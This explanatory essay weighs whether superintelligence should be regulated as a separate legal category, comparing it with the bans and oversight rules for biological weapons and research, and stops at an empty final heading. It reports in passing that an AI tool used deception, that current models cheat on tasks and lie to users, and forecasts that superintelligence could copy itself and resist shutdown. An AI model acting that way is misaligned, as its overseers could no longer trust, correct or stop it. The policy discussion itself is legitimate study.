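# Should superintelligence be regulated as a separate category, as biological weapons research is?

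## What superintelligence means and what a separate legal category would change

As of December 2026, a company in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom does not need any authority's approval before it starts training an AI model more capable than any it has built before. It may have to publish a safety plan or notify a regulator.

Treaties and criminal laws forbid anyone to make a biological weapon, and in some countries scientists must pass a review before trying to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno noted early on, in The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, that a great deal of regulation covered experiments that might accidentally produce a "smart" laboratory animal, such as putting human neurons into a primate embryo. No regulation covered the engineering that might produce a machine of human intelligence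 or beyond, though he thought such a machine was far more likely than such an animal.

Campaigners and some legislators now want to close that gap for superintelligence by making it a separate legal category, meaning a class of technology with its own rules on who may develop, hold or use it. These rules would apply before any harm occurs.

### What the word covers

Most writers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. Exceeding it in one domain is not enough. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reported that programs already played chess and Go far better than the best people. Chess programs did not need a new law. The word also normally refers to future systems, and The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* cites a description that contrasts them with the weaker AI of today.

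Human-level AI, the level just below superintelligence, would match people across a broad range of mental work without surpassing them. AI may not stay at this level for long. Brundage and colleagues observed that programs that reach human level at a task have often gone on to beat the best human at it. Moreno, in the essay for the Hastings Center, predicted that a machine as intelligent as a person could write software that no person could write, so it would overtake its makers at once. This process, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same, is called recursive self-improvement. The prediction assumes that steps slower than thinking, such as making chips or running experiments, don't hold the process back.

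Legislators who find the forecast plausible have a reason to set a low threshold for superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill in the US Congress, counts systems that "match or exceed" human performance as superintelligence, which includes human-level AI.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the term "a moving relative benchmark", since a model drops out of the group when better ones appear. Superintelligence is defined against human performance, which is a steadier standard. A law on frontier models would therefore always cover some models, while a law on superintelligence might cover none for years and then become extremely important. The two categories would overlap if a future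 frontier model turned out to be superintelligent.

The US government has made the term "superintelligence" less clear. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the legal definition stayed the same, so for now the federal phrase covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, including a film recommender. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, though only Congress can change the statute. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found agencies using both terms on the same web pages, and quoted Representative Ted Lieu's prediction that Congress would reserve "SI" for models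 at or near superintelligence in its earlier sense.

AI can also be sorted by control as well as ability. Tegmark (2023), a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, described three categories to US senators in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*. Narrow systems perform one task or work in one domain. Controllable general-purpose systems handle many tasks, including some their designers never planned for, at a level up to that of the brightest people and above it in some domains. Uncontrollable systems, which he equates with superintelligence, would far outperform people at nearly every kind of mental work, and "therefore by definition", he writes, nobody could understand or control them.

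That "therefore" assumes people could not control a system far more capable than themselves, which is a question for engineering and evidence that a definition can't settle. Tegmark's scheme also has no obvious place for a general-purpose model of roughly human ability that its developers fail to control. It is cleaner to define superintelligence by capability alone and argue about control separately. The scheme is still useful because Tegmark attached a legal treatment to each class. He thought existing sector rules might be enough for much narrow AI. Highly capable general-purpose systems, and narrow systems in high-risk settings such as critical infrastructure, would need an independent audit and a licence before deployment. Nobody would get a licence to develop an uncontrollable system, at least until its safeguards were certain.

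### Liability, permission and prohibition

Suppose the company goes ahead and sells its model to a hospital. A year later, the model deletes patient records and patients come to harm.

If the law treats the model like ordinary software, it first applies at this point. The company needed no approval to train or sell the model. The hospital and the patients must now go to court and show that the company's conduct or product caused them a loss. In a negligence claim, they must also show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which some product rules impose, they need not prove fault. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that a British legal taskforce concluded that either route might apply to AI harms in English private law. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, the task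 force's vice chair, has pointed to existing product-liability law as part of the answer for AI developers.

Under liability alone, a reckless company pays nothing if its model happens to hurt nobody. The prospect of a lawsuit can still make a company careful in advance, provided that it expects both itself and the claimants to be around afterwards. Moreno worried about the case where they are not, because a recall may come too late once a machine has overtaken people.

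Under a permission system, a company must convince a regulator that its product is safe enough before it can sell it. Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers already work this way, and Tegmark held up their US regulators, the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration, as models for AI. The burden of proof moves from the injured person to the developer. A company can be penalised for going ahead without a licence, or for breaking the licence's terms, even if no one is harmed.

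The timing of regulatory checks on AI matters because a check before release still lets the company train the model and run it internally, while a check before training can prevent the model from being built. Tegmark asked for both, with a review of safety and security protocols before training and an assessment of risks and benefits before deployment.

Under a prohibition, nobody weighs the company's safety evidence, because the legislature has already decided to ban the work. The law applies before the work begins, and it penalizes building or possessing the forbidden thing. The burden of proof returns to the state, but the prosecutor only has to prove that the defendant built, or tried to build, what the statute describes, not that anyone suffered harm. A great deal therefore depends on how the statute describes it. The sanctions can be severe. Senator Bernie Sanders wants penalties on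 a par with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, and a bill before the UK parliament would enforce its ban on superintelligence with large fines or imprisonment.

A licensing requirement can be strict enough to work as a ban. Tegmark would withhold a licence for uncontrollable AI until people can be "absolutely certain" of the safeguards, a standard that hardly any technology has ever met. The difference from an outright ban is that a regulator could later lift the restriction without going back to the legislature.

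Requiring permission to build superintelligence or prohibiting it would create a separate legal category, but liability for harm would not. Disclosure duties fall in between because they bind a developer before anything has gone wrong but leave the developer free to build.

### Dual use, misuse and loss of control

Dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of drones, which need much the same abilities to deliver parcels as to deliver explosives. Such technology is hard to regulate because banning it also removes its benefits, while banning only the harmful uses leaves it available to people willing to break the law. Brundage and colleagues considered AI dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence, because some tasks that need intelligence are benign and others aren't. US policy has begun to reflect this idea. In *Controlling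 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service interprets Trump's June 2026 order on AI security as treating frontier models as potential dual-use tools, comparable to the sensors and lasers already covered by an international export-control arrangement.

The bomber with a drone is a case of misuse, in which a person uses technology to do deliberate harm. Suppose instead that nobody wants any harm, but the drone stops responding to signals to land and its owner cannot bring it down. That is a small version of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised by the Center for American Progress, groups loss of control with malfunctions and treats deliberate misuse, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological attack, separately. Brundage and colleagues drew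 a similar line in 2018, when they studied only intentional harm and left unintended harm to the field of AI safety.

Misuse and loss of control call for different law. Misuse has a culprit whom the state can deter, catch and punish, so a rule against the harmful act can help at least somewhat. Loss of control may involve no criminal, only a developer who misjudged a system, and in the worst case no working authority would remain to hold a trial. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the UK bill, had loss of control in mind when he told parliament that superintelligence would be an entity in its own right, able to copy itself and resist shutdown. Out-Law mentions recent disclosures by AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, including one about a tool that used deception to reach its objective. That is troubling, but it falls far short of showing that a system could seize a country's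 infrastructure. The two dangers can also combine if someone deliberately releases a system that nobody, including that person, can then stop.

Washington has addressed both. The June order concentrates on cyber capabilities and tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against hackers who use AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, addresses loss of control. The companies promised, among other things, to monitor whether their models behave as intended and to keep them from breaking into computer systems unprompted. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House announced deadlines on 3 December, including the end of the year for hiring outside auditors. The promises are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces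 formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

### Current law and the four positions

As of December 2026, American, European and British law all treat frontier models more like ordinary software than like dangerous pathogens. No US federal statute requires a licence for them. The June order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), offers developers a voluntary framework for giving the government early access and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that mandatory licensing would need a statute. The Center for American Progress replies that a licensing system already exists in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to force two Anthropic models out of public use temporarily. Three states require disclosure, an approach that the American Enterprise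 Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers the right starting point. California's law, in force since January, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish risk frameworks and report critical safety incidents or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Polk notes, and Illinois also requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit, as KPMG reports. Congress has not overridden these laws, but a pending bill would limit them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify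 the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents or face fines, but does not need a licence. The UK has no statute specific to frontier models and relies on general law. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, and such bills rarely pass.

There are four main positions on whether to change this. Sanders and Casar would ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has rules in place. Supporters of licensing would let a company train its model once it has shown a regulator that it can keep the model safe and contained. Others would outlaw particular uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, without restricting how models are developed. Opponents of any separate category would rely on existing law and on standards that develop from industry practice. One reason, which the American Enterprise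 Institute gave in arguing against government vetting of models, is that licensing can end up protecting established companies from newcomers.

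## How the law separates biological weapons, dangerous research and ordinary biology

The four positions draw on different parts of biology law. The law bans biological weapons but allows other research on dangerous organisms, though a laboratory may first have to register, vet its staff or pass a review. The rest of biology, which is nearly all of it, follows general safety rules, and regulators mostly get involved when someone wants to test a product on people, release it or sell it.

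Whether something counts as a biological weapon depends on its purpose. For research, some rules depend on the organism and others on the experiment. Anyone who wants to regulate superintelligence as the law regulates dangerous biology has to choose which of these tests to copy.

### The ban on weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and 189 states now belong to it, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, so states could still make and store them. Under Article I of the BWC, members promise never, under any circumstances, to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. They must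 also destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful ends, and must not help anyone else to get them. Article IV requires each state to enforce the prohibition on its own territory, so that it also binds scientists and companies. The treaty has no inspectors to check compliance.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans microbes and toxins by purpose and quantity, a method called the general-purpose criterion. The ban covers microbes and toxins, whatever their origin, "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes. Prophylactic work prevents disease, as a vaccine does, and protective work includes testing masks and detectors. The drafters could not simply ban dangerous microbes and toxins because vaccine makers often have to grow the microbe their vaccine protects against, and doctors treat muscle spasms with tiny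 doses of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that the ban on biological agents is therefore not absolute.

The criterion doesn't go out of date as a list would. The ban covers a microbe unknown in 1972, or one designed next year, as soon as someone holds it without a peaceful reason. But the same microbe can be lawful in one building and unlawful in another, so somebody has to judge why it is there.

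Equipment raises the same difficulty. Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed for hostile use. The United States took this to mean items whose design shows that they could have no other use, or that their makers intended them to be capable of hostile use. The ICRC comments that few items would meet that test.

Congress enacted section 175 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* in 1990 to implement the BWC. Under that section, anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. The same penalty applies to attempts, threats and conspiracies, and to helping a foreign state or an organisation do so. The law also applies abroad if an American commits the offence or is its victim.

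In 2001 Congress added a lesser crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for knowingly possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies in the circumstances. This test resembles the general-purpose criterion. A prosecutor who relies on it need not prove that the holder meant to hurt anyone. The law excludes microbes that nobody has collected from their natural surroundings, such as anthrax spores in a farmer's soil.

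The law treats smallpox differently. Since 2004 it has been a crime to knowingly make, acquire, possess or use variola, the virus that causes it, without authorisation from the Secretary of Health and Human Services. A peaceful purpose is no defence, and the minimum sentence is 25 years. Because the crime depends on what the material is, Congress had to define the virus closely. The definition covers any virus that can cause human smallpox, and any derivative of variola major that contains more than 85 percent of the gene sequence of either variola major or variola minor.

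The BWC bans microbes only when they are held for hostile purposes, and a law against using AI to make weapons would work the same way. A ban on superintelligence itself, whatever its builders want it for, would be more like the smallpox provision. Its drafters would need a threshold for what counts as superintelligence, like the 85 percent genetic threshold for what counts as smallpox virus.

### Registration for listed organisms

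In 1995 a microbiologist in the United States bought three vials of the plague bacterium after giving false reasons for wanting them. The microbiologist was later convicted of mail and wire fraud. Congress was worried by how easily people could legally obtain such organisms, so in 1996 it ordered a list of the most dangerous ones and a register of the laboratories that transferred them. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people, Congress extended the rules to possession and use.

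The Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* gives this history and describes the present system. A "select agent" is an organism the government has listed because it could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The list also includes toxins. Its 63 entries include the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, and the poison ricin. When officials decide whether to list a threat to people, they must consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is and whether treatments or vaccines exist, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. They must review the list at least every two years.

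A laboratory that wants to work with anything on the list must first register, and the program's staff must approve the application. Staff also inspect registered sites, sometimes without warning. In 2024 they carried out 196 inspections, and 230 organisations held registrations. The FBI checks each person who will have access. Federal law bars several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, members of terrorist organisations and most nationals of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. The laboratory must promptly report any theft, loss or release, which can include a needlestick. Laboratories must meet further requirements for Tier 1 agents, the ones terrorists could most easily use for mass killing.

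Unlike section 175, these rules make no exception for good intentions. A scientist who knowingly keeps a listed organism without registering can go to prison for up to five years, even if the work was meant to find a cure. Someone in one of the excluded groups faces up to ten years. The government can also fine a laboratory up to $500,000 or suspend its registration.

A list is easy to apply because a scientist can look up an organism and see whether it is regulated. But it covers only the organisms that have been added to it. SARS-CoV, which caused the 2003 outbreak, is a select agent, but its close relative SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, is not. It can be unclear whether the rules cover viruses that combine genes from listed and unlisted relatives, and the program encourages laboratories to submit them for a ruling.

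These rules also govern materials much more than knowledge. They do not specifically restrict publishing research about select agents, so a team could lawfully publish findings about an agent that it could not lawfully send to an unregistered colleague. The rules also depend on the type of experiment as well as the organism. The contents list reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, includes a section on "restricted experiments", which need separate approval even in a registered laboratory.

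### Review for kinds of experiment

Two registered laboratories may work with the same bacterium, one testing disinfectants on it and the other trying to make it resist a vaccine. Registration treats them much the same, but a policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) distinguishes between them. DURC is life-science research that somebody could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. This includes misuse of knowledge as well as organisms, so a published method can be a concern even if no organism leaves the laboratory.

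The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) crossed two lists. One had 15 agents and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola virus and highly pathogenic bird flu. The other had seven effects that an experiment might produce:

- making the agent more harmful
- defeating immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural reason
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
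- making it hardier, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Only projects that matched both lists were considered further. Officials at the funding agency then decided whether the project met the definition of DURC. If it did, they weighed its risks against its benefits and worked out a plan with the researchers to reduce the danger. The plan might include changing the experiment's design, tightening security or agreeing on how to publish the results. If no such plan was enough, the agency could ask the researchers to leave details out of a paper, or it could classify the research or refuse to fund it.

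The 2012 policy applied to research that the federal government funded or conducted. It worked through grants and contracts and created no crime. In 2014 the Obama administration added a policy for the universities and other institutions that do the research. The White House's *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise* presented it as building on the 2012 policy. A notice in the Federal Register (2014) described section 175 and the BWC as laws that complement both policies. The criminal law covers people who want a weapon, while DURC review adds oversight of scientists who have no such aim but whose work might help someone who does.

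Meanwhile the argument had moved to gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The disputed kind, which makes pathogens more dangerous, became notorious after two groups made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, as The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* recounts. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for a narrow set of these studies. According to HHS, the US health department, the pause covered work that would make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or help them spread between mammals by respiratory droplets. Officials were to use the time to assess the risks and benefits and develop a new policy. When it announced the pause, the U.S. government (2014) acknowledged that such studies help in preparing for pandemics and developing countermeasures.

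The policy framework that followed in 2017 gave departments guidance on setting up their own reviews of research that might enhance "potential pandemic pathogens". It left the DURC rules in place, so scientists then had two overlapping systems to follow, plus the select agent rules.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, issued in May 2024, merged the two systems and widened them. Its Category 1 still covered only projects that combined a listed agent with a listed experimental outcome, but both lists grew. The agents now included every select agent, all the microbes in the top risk group of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and most of those in the next group down. The list of outcomes now had nine entries. A project still had to meet the definition of dual use research of concern as well, and both the institution and the funding agency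 reviewed it.

Category 2 covered work with any pathogen that was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill, or that the experiment might turn into such a pathogen. It had no fixed list of organisms. The project also had to involve an extinct or already enhanced pathogen, or be likely to make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. A panel at the level of the government department reviewed these projects, which could proceed only if the funding agency decided the benefits justified the risks. Surveillance and vaccine production were normally outside this category.

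A rule like this must cover results that nobody has obtained yet. The 2024 policy applied when an outcome was "reasonably anticipated", meaning that scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. They did not have to be confident that it would happen, but an outcome that was technically possible and highly unlikely did not count. This standard is usable where experts have seen many similar experiments, but harder to apply where they have seen none.

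The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. In the order, published by the White House as *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), he accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. He also told agencies to suspend federal funding for such work until a new policy was ready and to develop a strategy for research done without federal money, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's summary, *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*. The replacement arrived more than ten months after the deadline.

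### The July 2026 policy

NIH announced the new policy on 28 July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director described it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy prohibits federal funding for this research, but stopping all of it in the United States would take further legislation, according to a footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

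The policy drops the list of organisms. Research now counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it involves any biological agent, if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and if it could result in "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects of 2012. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of them to a 2004 study known as the Fink report. Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virology, welcomes the case-by-case oversight of grey areas because no set of lists could cover everything biology might produce. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which nobody has made and which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

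The earlier policies let an agency fund a dangerous experiment if the benefits were large enough. The new policy appears to rule that out, but under another footnote, officials are to weigh the possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm to society. Benefits may therefore still count when officials decide whether a project fits the definition.

Research that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can still get funding after a review. The scientist and a committee at the institution assess the risks and benefits and write a plan, which goes to a single independent body for the whole federal government. That body should normally answer within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases. It makes sure the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, so the plan has to change the experiment itself, not just add better locks and masks, until it no longer risks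 the forbidden result. If such a result turns up unexpectedly, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

For work abroad, separate rules bar agencies from funding life-science research in countries that the government lists as of concern, or research outside the United States by listed institutions or people. Before funding research elsewhere abroad, agencies must assess the risk and the institution's ability to supervise the work.

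The policy applies to federal funding agencies, institutions that take federal money for life-science research, and scientists who receive or apply for it. These institutions must check all their life-science research against the policy's definitions, including projects without federal funding, and report any privately funded work that meets them. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar, but it may lose later grants if it doesn't. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) warns that false certifications could also expose them to claims under the law against defrauding the government.

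Agencies have two conflicting deadlines for issuing detailed guidance. One passage gives them 120 days, which ended in mid-November 2026, and another gives them 180, which would end in mid-January 2027. The 2025 funding suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review bodies are in place.

The policy treats designing an organism with AI differently from making one. Scientists may use federal money to develop and use software that designs new biological agents, as long as the work stays on the computer and involves no foreign entity of concern. If they propose to make or modify an agent from such a design, the policy applies as it would to any other experiment. The White House science office will also convene a group of agencies to follow developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes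 this group as a new oversight body that will review the technology, but the policy tells it only to "monitor" developments and gives it no power to stop a project. The 2024 policy had at least encouraged institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable the design of a pandemic pathogen.

### Ordinary biotechnology

Most genetic engineering is not subject to these restrictions. In 1982 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria, and diabetics have injected it ever since. The manufacturer had to show that the insulin was safe and effective, but it did not need a special licence to engineer bacteria.

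US regulators still mostly review one product at a time. The FDA handles medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency handles pesticides, including those that engineered plants produce, and the Department of Agriculture checks whether a modified plant could become a pest. An approval covers one product, so a company has to apply again to sell a different one. The European Union also authorises genetically modified crops individually, but there the use of genetic modification itself triggers the procedure.

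Rules also cover the laboratory work behind such products. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes requirements for handling artificially combined or synthesised genetic material, and a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. These are routine precautions and don't imply that the research is suspect.

Even the rules for ordinary biology, the lightest tier, are stricter than current US law on frontier models. Tegmark's example for AI, the FDA, comes from this tier. Requiring registration and staff checks before anyone may possess a model would be closer to how the law treats anthrax.

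### One project under all the rules

Suppose a university team with a federal grant wants to develop a vaccine against a common respiratory virus that isn't on any list of dangerous pathogens. The lead scientist states in writing that the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, and the team follows the usual safety rules. The team needs the FDA's permission to test the vaccine on people, and later to sell it.

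If the virus is instead a select agent, the university must register before the first sample arrives, the FBI must check everyone who will have access, and inspectors may arrive unannounced. These rules apply because of the organism, even though the aim is still a vaccine and the methods may be the same.

A team studying the same common virus might instead want to know whether it could evolve to escape the vaccine, and propose to find out by making a version that does. The 2012 policy would not have required a review, because the virus was not one of the 15 it covered. Under the 2024 policy, the proposal would have gone to a department-level panel if the new version seemed likely to be capable of causing a pandemic. Since July 2026, the team cannot get federal money for the experiment if the vaccine-escaping version could do serious harm to society. If that outcome is only a possibility,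 the team can redesign the experiment and submit it for review. A private company that takes no federal funds could make the same virus without breaking this policy. A university team with a federal grant could also use AI to predict the dangerous version, provided that it never made the virus and no foreign entity of concern took part.

In the final case, the organism and the experiment stay the same but the purpose changes. One member of the team starts setting aside samples of the common virus to infect people. That person has committed a crime under section 175 and could go to prison for life, even though the virus is on no list, the experiment needed no special review and nobody has fallen ill.

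## The case for banning superintelligence as biological weapons are banned

The people campaigning to ban superintelligence want to keep most AI legal. Andrea Miotti, who founded the non-profit ControlAI, calls AI in general vital for defence, science and the economy. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti uses "superintelligence" to mean swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and no human could control. Miotti thinks such swarms could overpower any government, wherever they came from, and wants states to prohibit their development worldwide. ControlAI is behind the bill before the UK parliament and has shown a draft to congressional offices in Washington.

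Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a similar demand, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories in total. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go further than either group, arguing in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would drive humanity extinct.

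### The argument for prohibition

These campaigners disagree about how much to ban, but they share an argument with five premises:

1. A superintelligence would act on its own and would not be a tool.
2. No known method would keep it under human control.
3. One failure could be irreversible.
4. No state gains from a system that nobody controls.
5. The rest of AI can continue without it.

They conclude that governments should forbid anyone to build superintelligence, and should do so before anyone can.

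The claims about control and irreversibility matter most, because together they would make it reckless to build such a system now. The argument doesn't require either to be certain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller and less likely disasters. The claim that superintelligence would act on its own helps explain why control would be hard. The last two premises are about whether a ban could last and what its downsides would be.

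In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former UK defence secretary Des Browne contrasts superintelligence with the nuclear weapons he was once responsible for. He writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, and he expects superintelligent systems to do all three. The usual definition of superintelligence covers only ability, so it doesn't imply these behaviours. A system could beat people at most mental work and still do nothing until asked a question. Browne's premise is therefore a forecast about what companies will build, and the growing use of AI agents for long software tasks gives it some support. If superintelligence turned out to be a tool, whoever held it might become enormously powerful. States would then want it more, and the law would have to govern who may hold it and for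 what purpose.

The premise about control draws on how developers make AI. An automated training process sets the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and engineers cannot reliably read those numbers to explain a decision or adjust them to give the model a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues add that current models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Browne recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

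That is good evidence that we lack a control method today, but it can't show that we will still lack one when superintelligence arrives. Miotti's definition avoids this problem by counting only systems that no human can control, but it leaves open whether companies will ever build one. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made this objection in *Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution debate with Tegmark. He said people can describe a machine that does terrible things without showing that anyone will make it. If researchers found a dependable way to control superintelligence, the main reason for a ban would disappear, and a licence could require companies to use that method.

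In the same debate, Tegmark accepted that societies usually learn from accidents, as when deaths on the road led to laws on seat belts and speed limits. He thinks this approach fails once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is unacceptable, which is why the law bans people from buying hydrogen bombs instead of relying on lawsuits after the harm is done. Ball agreed that liability works poorly for extreme risks, because the damages could exceed everything a company owns. The case for acting in advance would be much weaker if people could recover from losing control of a superintelligence, for instance by shutting it down after a few days of damage. Governments could then write rules in response to experience, as they did for cars.

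Aaron Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that an uncontrolled superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would give a state no advantage over its rivals, because the system would kill everyone, including its owner. Tegmark expects the Chinese Communist Party to agree, since it would be unlikely to let a company build something that could overthrow it.

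Governments might still disagree about whether they could keep control of superintelligence. Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, concedes that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage from it. He replies that none of them has an interest in losing control of its own military systems, but this will not deter a government that is confident it can keep control. If many governments are this confident, or if their confidence is justified, a ban may still be right, but every government will have a reason to cheat. A country that stopped alone would also gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

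Supporters of a ban also expect controllable tools to provide most of what people want from AI. Tegmark's examples are two narrow systems, self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But some of the biggest recent advances have come from general-purpose models. For example, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, after working on it with the company's Claude model. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer reacted by warning that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it.

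Ball had imagined something similar in the debate, describing a system that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up science and out-argues any lawyer, yet poses none of the dangers Tegmark fears. He thinks a ban would probably cover it. If he is right, the ban could prevent medical advances that would have saved lives. It might still be justified if the risk of extinction is high enough, but its supporters could no longer say that it would leave the rest of AI largely unaffected.

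### What the biological precedent adds

Campaigners cite several technologies that the world has given up or restricted. Time's *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) points to the ozone hole, which stabilised after countries acted together. Tegmark said in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* that human cloning could have made a fortune, but that scientists and the public found it disgusting and it was eventually banned. Scher cites the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.

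The BWC shows that states can agree to ban the development of a weapon as well as its use, without shutting down the underlying science. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and limited American research on them to defence. Seven years after the BWC came into force, US regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. Biology has since advanced so quickly that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) complained that international safety arrangements were falling behind.

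This supports the claim that other AI work could continue, but only up to a point. The BWC can allow medical work because it bans microbes according to their purpose. A ban on superintelligence could not make that exception, because the ban's supporters think the system would be dangerous whatever its makers intended. They would have to distinguish superintelligence from useful AI by what it can do. Scher admits that this is harder than for most weapons, since making AI more powerful tends to make it both more useful and more dangerous. Scher cites the weapons treaties as evidence that banning a technology is not a crazy idea, but does not suggest that banning superintelligence would be easy.

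### A ban until it is safe, or a permanent ban

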